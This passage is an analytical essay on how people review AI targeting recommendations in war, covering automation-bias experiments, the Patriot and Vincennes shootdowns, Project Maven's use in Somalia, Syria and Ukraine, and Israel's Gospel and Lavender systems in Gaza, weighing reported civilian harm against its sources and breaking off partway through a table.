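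Errors of this kind can increase without increasing the total number of errors. Suppose a tool makes 20 mistakes in 100 recommendations and its user catches 12, so 8 get through. If an upgrade cuts the mistakes to 5, fewer get through even if the user stops checking altogether. But if the old tool made only 10 mistakes and the user caught 6, the same upgrade would raise the number that get through from 4 to 5 if the user stopped checking. Reduced checking is therefore most likely to cancel out an accuracy gain when the tool is already good, which is also when a force has least reason to suspect a problem.

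The experiments on targets provide little evidence about this effect, because half of the advice was wrong and participants did not learn during the main rounds how often the adviser had been right. An analyst who has seen a system perform well for months has much more reason to trust it, and may be less prepared for its next mistake.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two military accidents often cited in this debate were more complicated, according to the official inquiries, than the usual account, in which one crew trusted a machine too much and the other too little.

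On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The descending Tornado met the software's criteria for such missiles, which were very broad because they covered types available worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq.

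The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This is good evidence of over-reliance on the system, but the inquiry found other contributing causes. The Tornado had a fault, unknown to its crew, in the equipment that should have identified it as friendly. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew didn't have a full picture of the airspace. The inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement, which the Patriot crew had followed.

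The Register (2004) quoted a description of the Americans involved as "inexperienced", but the Ministry of Defence found that the crew were fully trained and faulted the emphasis of their training. The difference affects who should fix the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* argues that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions in the organisation rather than with an individual operator's bias. The Tornado case fits that description well. A second Patriot accident in 2003 killed Nathan White, a pilot returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Horowitz and Kahn trace both accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, but the British findings concern only the Tornado.

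The other accident took place on 3 July 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The crew killed 290 people after mistaking the airliner for an F-14 fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. *What is Human in Judgment?* uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system supposedly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

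The official record contradicts that version, since Aegis gave the crew no correct identification to reject. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote that Aegis had collected accurate sensor data but had never been "advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which was a matter for human judgement.

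The crew reached the wrong identification themselves. An operator picked up a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. Crowe thought the signal might have come from another aircraft, because the operator had aimed the equipment at the area around the Bandar Abbas airfield and it did not automatically follow the airliner. Another crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Three others supported him, though the investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently. Some 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, the captain decided to fire.

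Crowe doubted that either mistake was decisive. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, the aircraft was heading towards it and did not answer warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". His view deserves some caution because he was defending the crew's conduct and held Iran principally responsible. The crew had accurate data, but not in a form that prevented a fatal misreading, and Crowe still recommended redesigning the Aegis displays to help with rapid decisions. He also suggested showing plainly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

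The misreading also went up the chain of command. Crowe first told the public that the airliner was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, and the investigation later found that he was wrong.

The Patriot crew accepted a false classification from a machine, while the Vincennes crew misread largely accurate data. More suspicion of the machine might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the Vincennes crew read the altitude correctly. Both crews expected an attack and had very little time, and neither had an independent source that could overturn the first identification before they fired.

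### From one recommendation to a list

The cadets' 8.3% is close to the careful reviewer's 10% in the worked example, and Holbrook's 58% to 67% is not far above the hurried reviewer's 50%, but the experimental rates may not apply to a commander who receives a list. Each participant answered before hearing the adviser, and so had an opinion to defend. A commander may know nothing about a site until it appears as a proposed target, which could make the proposal harder to resist. On the other hand, staff may have spent days vetting a deliberate target, and the commander can ask questions that no participant could.

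Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they see an AI recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced over-reliance. A targeting staff could adopt the idea by having analysts judge an image before they see the software's label or score. This would protect their judgement of that image, but the software might still have chosen which images they saw.

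The experiments leave out the main concern of the option-set argument. *What is Human in Judgment?* tested only one form of automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system gave no prompt, since participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. Tests of the software alone don't address this concern either. Drinkall found that all three language models he tested chose some civilian targets in simulated crises, but he didn't study how officers would respond to those choices.

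These results show that people can change a simulated decision to kill because a machine disagreed with them, even after it has told them the choice is theirs. They also give some reason to think that skilled users who can check the evidence will resist bad advice more often. They don't measure how often a commander would approve a bad target from a curated list, or notice that something was missing from it. Testing that would mean giving serving officers lists with known errors and omissions, and comparing their choices with those of officers who had the underlying intelligence but no list.

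## Project Maven, 2017 to 2024: flagging images for human review

The US military began fielding software of this kind in 2017 through Project Maven. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026, said in an interview carried by Techyes that analysts sometimes got through as little as 4% of their drone video. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran Maven day to day, wanted AI to look through the video instead.

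Much of what outsiders know about Maven's early years comes from Manson's book. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that she spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year. Her account is unusually detailed as a result, but it also relies on a man with a stake in how people remember the project.

### What the first software did

Maven used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. People first drew boxes around objects in frames of drone video and labelled each one, and by December 2017 they had labelled about 150,000 images. A model learned from these examples which patterns of pixels went with which label. It then drew boxes around objects such as people, vehicles and buildings in new video, and an analyst could look at them. The labels described only appearance, so a box marked "vehicle" did not show whose vehicle it was.

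The team had its algorithms in Somalia by the end of 2017. According to a Lawfare review of Manson's book, the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it, so it "may as well have been in a closet". Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it was sometimes useful for detecting people and vehicles.

The military had hoped to distinguish men, women and children. Manson explained in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft, one of the companies building the models, at one point decided that finer categories were too hard and kept only "people and vehicles". Experienced drone analysts can tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the software could not, partly because an object might cover as few as three pixels. Manson pointed out that a box labelled "person" does not help distinguish fighters from civilians, as the laws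 of war require. She also stressed that this early case does not represent today's algorithms.

The first models were crude and often wrong. In new terrain and uncertain conditions, their detection accuracy was below 30%, and at times below 10%, according to figures from Manson's book. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept that published these figures.

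A detector that poor can still change what people look at. Suppose "accuracy" here means the share of real objects that the software catches, and that analysts watch 4% of the video and spot every vehicle in it. Software that scanned all the video but caught only 10% of the vehicles would still point to two and a half times as many. The published figures don't include a rate of false flags, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the analysts' time the software would have wasted.

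### Google's description and the intended use

The public first heard of Maven in March 2018, when Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on it. Google told Fortune (2018) that its technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only." More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and Google let the contract lapse. Palantir then built the interface that became the Maven Smart System, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others supplied the AI models.

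Google's sentence described what the software did and made a promise about how people would use the results. The description fits everything known about the early models, but Manson disputes the promise, telling Techyes that it "is not what my reporting shows."

An employee who checked Google's claim against official documents in 2018 might have found nothing to contradict it. Manson told The Wire China that the memo launching Maven defined it very narrowly, as a way to apply AI to drone video, and that for several years even internal discussions did not mention the word "targeting". But she also said that Maven "was always about much more than that". According to a review of her book in Inside Story, Cukor had seen poor intelligence lead to the wrong targets in Afghanistan, and he focused on intelligence when he sought support for the project, although better intelligence would logically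 lead to better targeting.

Reports differ on whether Maven's backers meant to protect civilians. Manson told Democracy Now! that they hoped AI would make strikes more accurate and protect civilians as well as American and allied troops. Inside Story's reviewer of Manson's book concludes that their main goal was to save soldiers' lives and that they gave civilian casualties little attention. Both accounts could be true, since the project involved many people. Better detection could serve either aim, because a commander who knows what is in a street can use that knowledge to decide whether to fire.

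Cukor also wanted to change who saw the software's output. In most headquarters, intelligence staff find and describe things, and operations staff decide what to do about them. Manson told Hendrix that much of Cukor's fight was to "go around intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations." The official claim that AI only flags points of interest is reassuring largely because it implies that analysts check what the software flags before anyone decides to strike. If the output goes straight to operations staff, the software still flags images for human review, but the reviewer may be the person who orders the attack.

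### The strike near Barisha

A strike in Syria shows how short that distance could be. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept, reconstructs what happened some 300 metres away, using Manson's book and an interview that a survivor named Barakat gave to the American broadcaster NPR.

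Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, had finished a day's work at an olive press, and two friends were driving him home. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

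The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role in the strike became public only with Manson's book, so nobody outside the military could have asked about it when the case was recent. Her reporting is still the only source for that role.

If her account is right, the software drew attention to a vehicle, and a person judged that the vehicle was a threat. The software probably changed what the commander did, even though it did not decide to attack anyone. Without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, or might have learned of it from a soldier who had seen it more closely. Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which goes further than his evidence.

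Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. An engineer scoring it that night would have counted this as a better success than usual, because people had overlooked the vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was identifying it as an enemy vehicle, which the early models did not attempt to do, so higher detection accuracy would not have prevented it.

The same sequence would have been a strong argument for Maven if the vehicle had been carrying Islamic State fighters towards the raid. Soldiers in that position need to know quickly what is approaching. It is still unknown how much the commander could see besides the detection, and how many seconds or minutes passed before the order. Those facts would show whether a person had a real chance to catch the mistake.

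### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article also compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase. The data come from Airwars, which tracks alleged American strikes there. Bot Mutiny reports the strike and death counts and the shares in the last row of this table. The deaths per 100 strikes and the ratios are calculated from those figures.

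| Measure | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If the 153 later strikes had been as deadly on average as the earlier ones, they would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike. That increase is weak evidence of anything, because the difference between one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31) could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

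The increase in strikes is far too large to be due to chance, but looser rules for strikes are an obvious explanation apart from AI. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2020). This removed Obama-era rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon lowered the threshold for drone strikes that year, moved approval away from the White House and let more junior commanders authorise attacks. Any of these changes would tend to produce more strikes, and the weaker standard of certainty would tend to make each strike more dangerous to civilians. Shabibi acknowledges the looser rules and also mentions greater use of private contractors.

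The number of US strikes in Somalia has since changed more with the president than with the technology. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* lists 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first four and 51 in Joe Biden's four. Strikes fell by about three quarters under Biden, even as Maven expanded across the US military. These totals don't measure civilian deaths per strike, but they make it hard to attribute the surge after 2017 to Maven.

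The dates also weaken the before-and-after comparison. The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes some strikes made under them. A fairer test would compare those nine months with the two years that followed, because the rules would be roughly the same and only the software would differ. Nine months of strikes may be too few to show much, though. The "after" period also began before Maven was in regular use, because the operators disconnected it at first.

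Changes in record-keeping may also affect the comparison. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the main source of the records changed halfway through the second period. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The new comparison counts 104 in four years, probably because it includes strikes that Airwars attributes to the United States with less confidence.

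One strike from the second period is unusually well documented. In 2018 a missile hit a vehicle near El Buur, and the military announced that it had killed five "terrorists". The dead included a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes the military's review of the strike, which journalists obtained through a freedom of information request. The analysts had felt pressure to get the strike out quickly, and they disagreed about who was in the vehicle and how many people there were. Human failures like these would have raised the death toll with or without Maven. Software that put a box around the vehicle would not have settled either disagreement, though a reliable count of the passengers might have made the analysts pause.

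Researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven to show that it caused the rise in civilian deaths or prevented a larger one, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi concedes in the article that this makes drawing significant conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible". The Intercept's headline for the article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events, but many readers will take it as a claim about cause.

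Shabibi makes a stronger case when he writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told him and Airwars that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali figures neither support nor refute that claim. Palantir's interface came after Google left the project, so the company had little to do with the software that first reached Baledogle. The Pentagon holds the records that could settle the question, so the lack of evidence weakens the case of officials who cite Maven's benefits more than that of critics who can't see those records.

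### Points of interest for Ukraine

Maven's algorithms improved when the United States began helping Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. American personnel used them to look for Russian military equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces. Manson told Democracy Now! that the Americans called these locations "points of interest", the phrase Captain Hawkins used about Iran four years later.

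In Manson's account, "point of interest" meant "everything short of a target", and the Americans chose the term because they did not want the United States to count as a direct participant in the war. The distinction was partly real, since the Ukrainians decided what to attack, but it also served a political purpose unrelated to how much the information influenced them. In one case the Americans reported what they believed was a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

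The help was valuable because it came that quickly. Manson's sources told her that the Americans were far better than the Ukrainians at finding such launchers. But passing on the location, deciding to attack and carrying out the strike all had to fit into 18 minutes, which left little time for anyone to look for independent evidence. A point of interest sent to a unit with a weapon ready is very close to a target nomination, even if the sender doesn't call it one.

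### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to turn Maven from a video tool into a system for running strikes. From 2020 it tested the Maven Smart System in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition*, Emelia Probasco's 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that about 20 people using the system could match the output of the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had some 2,000 people.

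The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the figure depends on who is counted as part of the work. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 war took roughly 50 to 100 people six months. He was presumably describing a narrower task, but the saving measured from his baseline would be far smaller than a hundredfold. The saving was almost certainly large, since much of the older work was moving information by hand between systems that did not connect.

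Eliminating that copying was no loss in itself, but some of the 2,000 staff also had the chance to notice mistakes. A large staff can still miss them, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed, but a cell of 20 has fewer people who might know that a building has changed hands. Whether the corps lost useful checks along with the clerical work depends on which tasks it removed, which can't be determined from the ratio of 2,000 to 20.

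Manson visited the corps for Bloomberg and in February 2024 published figures on how well its people and software recognised a tank. People were right 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time and less than 30% in snow. Maven's advantage was the amount of video it could cover. If analysts watched 4% of the available video and caught 84% of the tanks in it, they would find about 3% of all the tanks, assuming the tanks were evenly spread. Software that watched all the video would find about 60%, or nearly 30% in snow.

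Neither figure measures how often a person or the software mistook something else for a tank, so neither shows how many bad flags reached the reviewers. Performance also dropped in snow, so good results in one climate are a poor guide to results in another.

In the same Bloomberg report, a targeting officer at the corps said that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cut the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. That is enough time to look at one image, but hardly enough to search for a second source. He described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been approving easy cases, or entries that other people had already checked, and the faster rate could reflect better-organised information as much as less thought. Still, few figures for how long a final approval took have been published,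 and this one comes from an exercise in which nobody was under attack.

### The strikes of February 2024

On 2 February 2024, US aircraft hit more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria, in retaliation for a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Later that month, six years after Google's statement, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Manson for Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms for computer vision had helped narrow down the targets. She said the command had also used AI to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea.

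Moore insisted that people checked the AI's output at every step and that no algorithm reached a conclusion and moved to the next stage by itself. That is plausible for the strikes in Iraq and Syria, because they came five days after the attack in Jordan and staff may have had files on many of the sites for much longer. They had far more time to check than the ground commander at Barisha. Rocket launchers and vessels can move, so checks on those targets must often have been quicker.

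She did not say how many of the 85 targets an algorithm flagged first, or how many flags the reviewers rejected, so her account does not show how much the software influenced the choice. If analysts already knew all seven sites, the software may only have helped them find particular buildings or vehicles, but if it suggested some of the sites, it had much more influence on the options considered.

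Centcom had also tried software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon for each target, but Moore said it frequently fell short of human planners. At that time, the command trusted AI more to find things than to propose what to do about them. Officials drew a similar distinction again in 2026.

That line had moved by spring 2026, when Manson told Democracy Now! that AI was helping US forces in Iran to identify and select targets and match them with weapons. By then Maven had more than 25,000 accounts and users in every American combatant command, and it used large language models as well as computer vision. The 60% score for recognising tanks comes from an earlier generation of software and does not measure the performance of what the military uses now. The officer's 45 seconds may be less outdated, because better models do not give a person more time to check their output.

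## Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender recommendation systems

The evidence on how people checked AI recommendations in Gaza comes mainly from Israeli intelligence officers, almost all of whom spoke to journalists anonymously. Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites to attack, while Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers say the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) relied heavily on both after 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, which governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240.

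### The Gospel: buildings and other sites

The Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, according to the Washington Post. It produces coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the military's list of places and people it may attack.

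Captain Hawkins used "point of interest" to mean something close to finding that fabric. But the Gospel also recommended attacks on private homes where suspected militants lived, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call. The article draws on seven unnamed current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One said that staff worked through a checklist without time to study a target in depth, and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

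The military has publicised the system's speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli outlet Ynet that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. On 2 November 2023 the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At Kochavi's rate, the system would have produced only about 2,700 in the 27 days since the Hamas attack. Either it had become much faster, or the announcement also counted many targets that were already in the army's target bank.

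The number of available targets affects how long a bombing campaign can last. Sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets with military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014, when it was hitting 100 to 200 a day. In 2023 it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or more than 400 a day. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the Gospel refilled the target bank, letting the campaign continue without a break. Even if analysts had vetted every target properly, the software would have influenced the war by giving commanders more targets to approve when they might otherwise have had to slow down.

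In December 2023, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* reported the military's claim that the Gospel identified combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Supporters add that finding an enemy's weapons sooner can shorten a war. RUSI's mid-2024 commentary *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that there was more evidence of speed than of accuracy. Its author had earlier argued that the Gospel played a fairly limited role in targeting, but wrote that the reports about Lavender had challenged many assumptions.

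### Lavender: people and scores

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published in April with Local Call, cites six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war. They said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The software learned which characteristics known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad shared, then looked for those characteristics in everyone else. According to the Post's sources, these included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing address or phone number.

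An officer whom the article calls B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number kept changing with the cut-off score, or "where you set the bar". He said that on days with too few targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

According to the officers, the army first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of the people it had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. From that point, the officers said, they had to treat a listing almost as an order and were not required to look at the raw intelligence behind it.

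For a suspected junior militant, the path from listing to strike then had four steps:

- An officer checked that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage, and that it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one.
- Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when the man entered his family's home.
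- Officers chose a weapon. Three sources said that they used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive ones.
- Officers compared the number of civilians likely to die with the number that commanders allowed.

Approval of the list also affected later choices by people with little authority. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision that senior officers should have made.

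### What the reported figures can support

The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged people by mistake, including police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers labelled as "Hamas operatives". Software trained on such examples is more likely to select other civilians with similar patterns of communication.

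If 10% of 37,000 listings were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, writes that the reported rate would mean thousands of misidentified civilians. But the 10% came from a sample. If that sample had 300 people, the true error rate could be from about 7% to 13% because of sampling error alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list. Affiliation with Hamas is also broader than membership of its military wing, so the share of listed people who were not fighters may have been higher than the error rate.

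The length of the list is another reason to doubt the 90% figure. The Gospel article gave an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found all of them, they would have made up only 81% of a list of 37,000. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad could account for some of the rest. But a test at one cut-off is weak evidence of the accuracy of a longer list made with a lower cut-off.

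It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked. B. said "thousands", and another officer said he had personally authorised strikes on hundreds of homes. The sources disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs. According to the account of the sample check, however, the sweeping approval came only about two weeks into the war, and a different source said everyone on Lavender's list went into the tracking system some weeks after that. If the first source is right, Lavender's least supervised period was very short.

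### The military's reply

After +972 shared its material with the Guardian, the IDF told the newspaper that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It said the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack, and that the IDF has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The IDF's directives require analysts to examine each target independently. They also require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm.

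A rule requiring independent examination does not show that analysts followed it, or that nobody relaxed it for junior targets. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with a public lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, of which +972 obtained footage and slides. The speaker, "Col. Yoav", led the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described software that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the decisions. His account does not depend on an anonymous source, but he did not call the system Lavender and was speaking before the war.

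The word "database" may still be partly accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that people define the attributes of a Hamas member, and that the software sorts residents by those attributes and displays their profiles for analysts. If the attributes were as broad as being male, of fighting age and connected to someone in Hamas's administration, a match would be weak evidence that the person was a lawful target. The same table of names could serve as a research aid or a kill list, depending on officers' orders.

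### From 20 seconds to five hours

The Post investigation drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. It reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Two people said that the IDF had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war.

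Those details suggest a more substantial review than B. described, but other parts of the investigation support his account. One soldier told the Post that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the target only had to be male. A source familiar with the vetting defended halving the work in wartime, but added that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

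*What is Human in Judgment?*, the study of West Point cadets, takes a firmer view in a footnote. It calls the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide "likely incorrect" and says Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. It cites only the Post investigation, which is good evidence that 20 seconds was not the general rule, but not that the shorter checks never happened.

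The accounts may differ partly because they describe different steps. B.'s 20 seconds was the time spent checking whether a listed person was male, and an assessment of civilian harm still had to follow. The Post's three minutes to five hours was the time analysts in a target centre spent vetting recommendations. Practice also seems to have varied between units and from week to week.

The size of the list limits how common the long reviews could have been. The Post reported that the target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If each spent eight hours a day only on Lavender's 37,000 names, reviewing them all would take less than a day at three minutes per name, about 15 days at an hour and 11 weeks at five hours. The soldiers also had to vet the Gospel's recommendations, so a five-hour review must have been rare. But the same calculation weakens the argument that they had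 no time to spend more than 20 seconds on each name.

The two investigations agree enough to make the scoring of residents and the male-only checks credible. But they may not be fully independent, because readers cannot tell whether some of the same people spoke to both.

Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press finding, based on company records, that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the attack. The records show rapid growth without relying on soldiers' memories, but they do not show that these products chose targets. The peak also came months after the weeks the Lavender sources described.

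### Listings, thresholds and accepted deaths

The harm in Gaza that people often blame on "the AI" had at least three causes: which people and buildings the software listed, where people set the thresholds, and how many civilian deaths commanders would accept.

The threshold here was more than a cut-off score, because people also decided that 90% was accurate enough, how much corroboration to require, and whether a police officer counted as a Hamas operative. The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss their analysis of Lavender in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org. They conclude that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The interview's title fairly describes what the sample check implied, because whoever approved sweeping use after seeing a 10% error rate knew that the list would contain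 civilians, even without knowing which people they were.

Some officers defended that choice. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that the army had to accept the margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He has a point about consistency, because grief and anger can distort human judgement too. His argument supports using the software to rank people, but it does not show that analysts were right to stop checking the results.

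Thresholds also mattered for buildings. A source who took part in earlier offensives told +972 that the army had asked staff to find high-rises where even half a floor could be attributed to Hamas. If that criterion was too loose, an analyst who carefully confirmed the link could still pass the proposal on. The IDF classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war as "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. An air force commander said that each had a legitimate military target. +972 did not report how many of these the Gospel had proposed.

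How many civilian deaths commanders would accept is a separate decision, and the reported figures are very high. Two of +972's sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and that it sometimes allowed more than 100 for senior commanders. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli rights group that collects soldiers' testimonies, gave the Post a figure of about 15 for a low-level member. The New York Times reported 20, also in December 2024. The IDF denies making such assessments by category.

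A hypothetical example separates the effect of errors in Lavender's list from the effect of a limit on civilian deaths. Suppose that Lavender lists 100 men, ten of them wrongly, and that each is at home with ten civilians. If every strike kills everyone in the house, 90 militants and 1,010 civilians die. A perfect list would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 people, but the other strikes would still kill 900 civilians. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would stop all 100 strikes, even with the faulty list.

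B. similarly said that when commanders cut the permitted number of deaths from 15 to five, it became very difficult to attack, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. Commanders then raised the limit again. This limit could therefore matter far more than the accuracy of the list in strikes on family homes.

The software still had a large effect because the total number of deaths permitted depended on the number of targets as well as the limit for each one. A high limit applied to a few dozen senior commanders would have permitted far fewer deaths than the same limit applied to tens of thousands of people. According to +972's sources, the army first decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank, then turned to automation because analysts could not vet so many people by the old method. On this account, the software made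 an existing policy practicable.

+972 has also published the case for human responsibility. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* points out that the systems rank people and buildings, and that Israel did not rely on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. A later article, TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, is a Turkish summary of a +972 investigation, and its headline calls the Israeli army genocidal. It describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the bombardment at which the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been hit. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why the number was not 5,000, and said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings flattened. The summary is partisan and second-hand, but if the exchange took place, the demand for more strikes came from Netanyahu, not the software.

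### What the final approval could catch

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) asks how much time, information and independence reviewers need to be an effective safeguard. Public debate about Gaza has focused on time, but the accounts differ just as much on what information the reviewer had.

| Account of the review | What the reviewer checks | What could be caught | What would probably pass |
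|---|---|---|---|
| IDF directives | Each target independently, with its own estimate of civilian harm | Mistaken identity, weak links to an armed group, excessive expected harm | Errors in intelligence that the software and the analyst both use |
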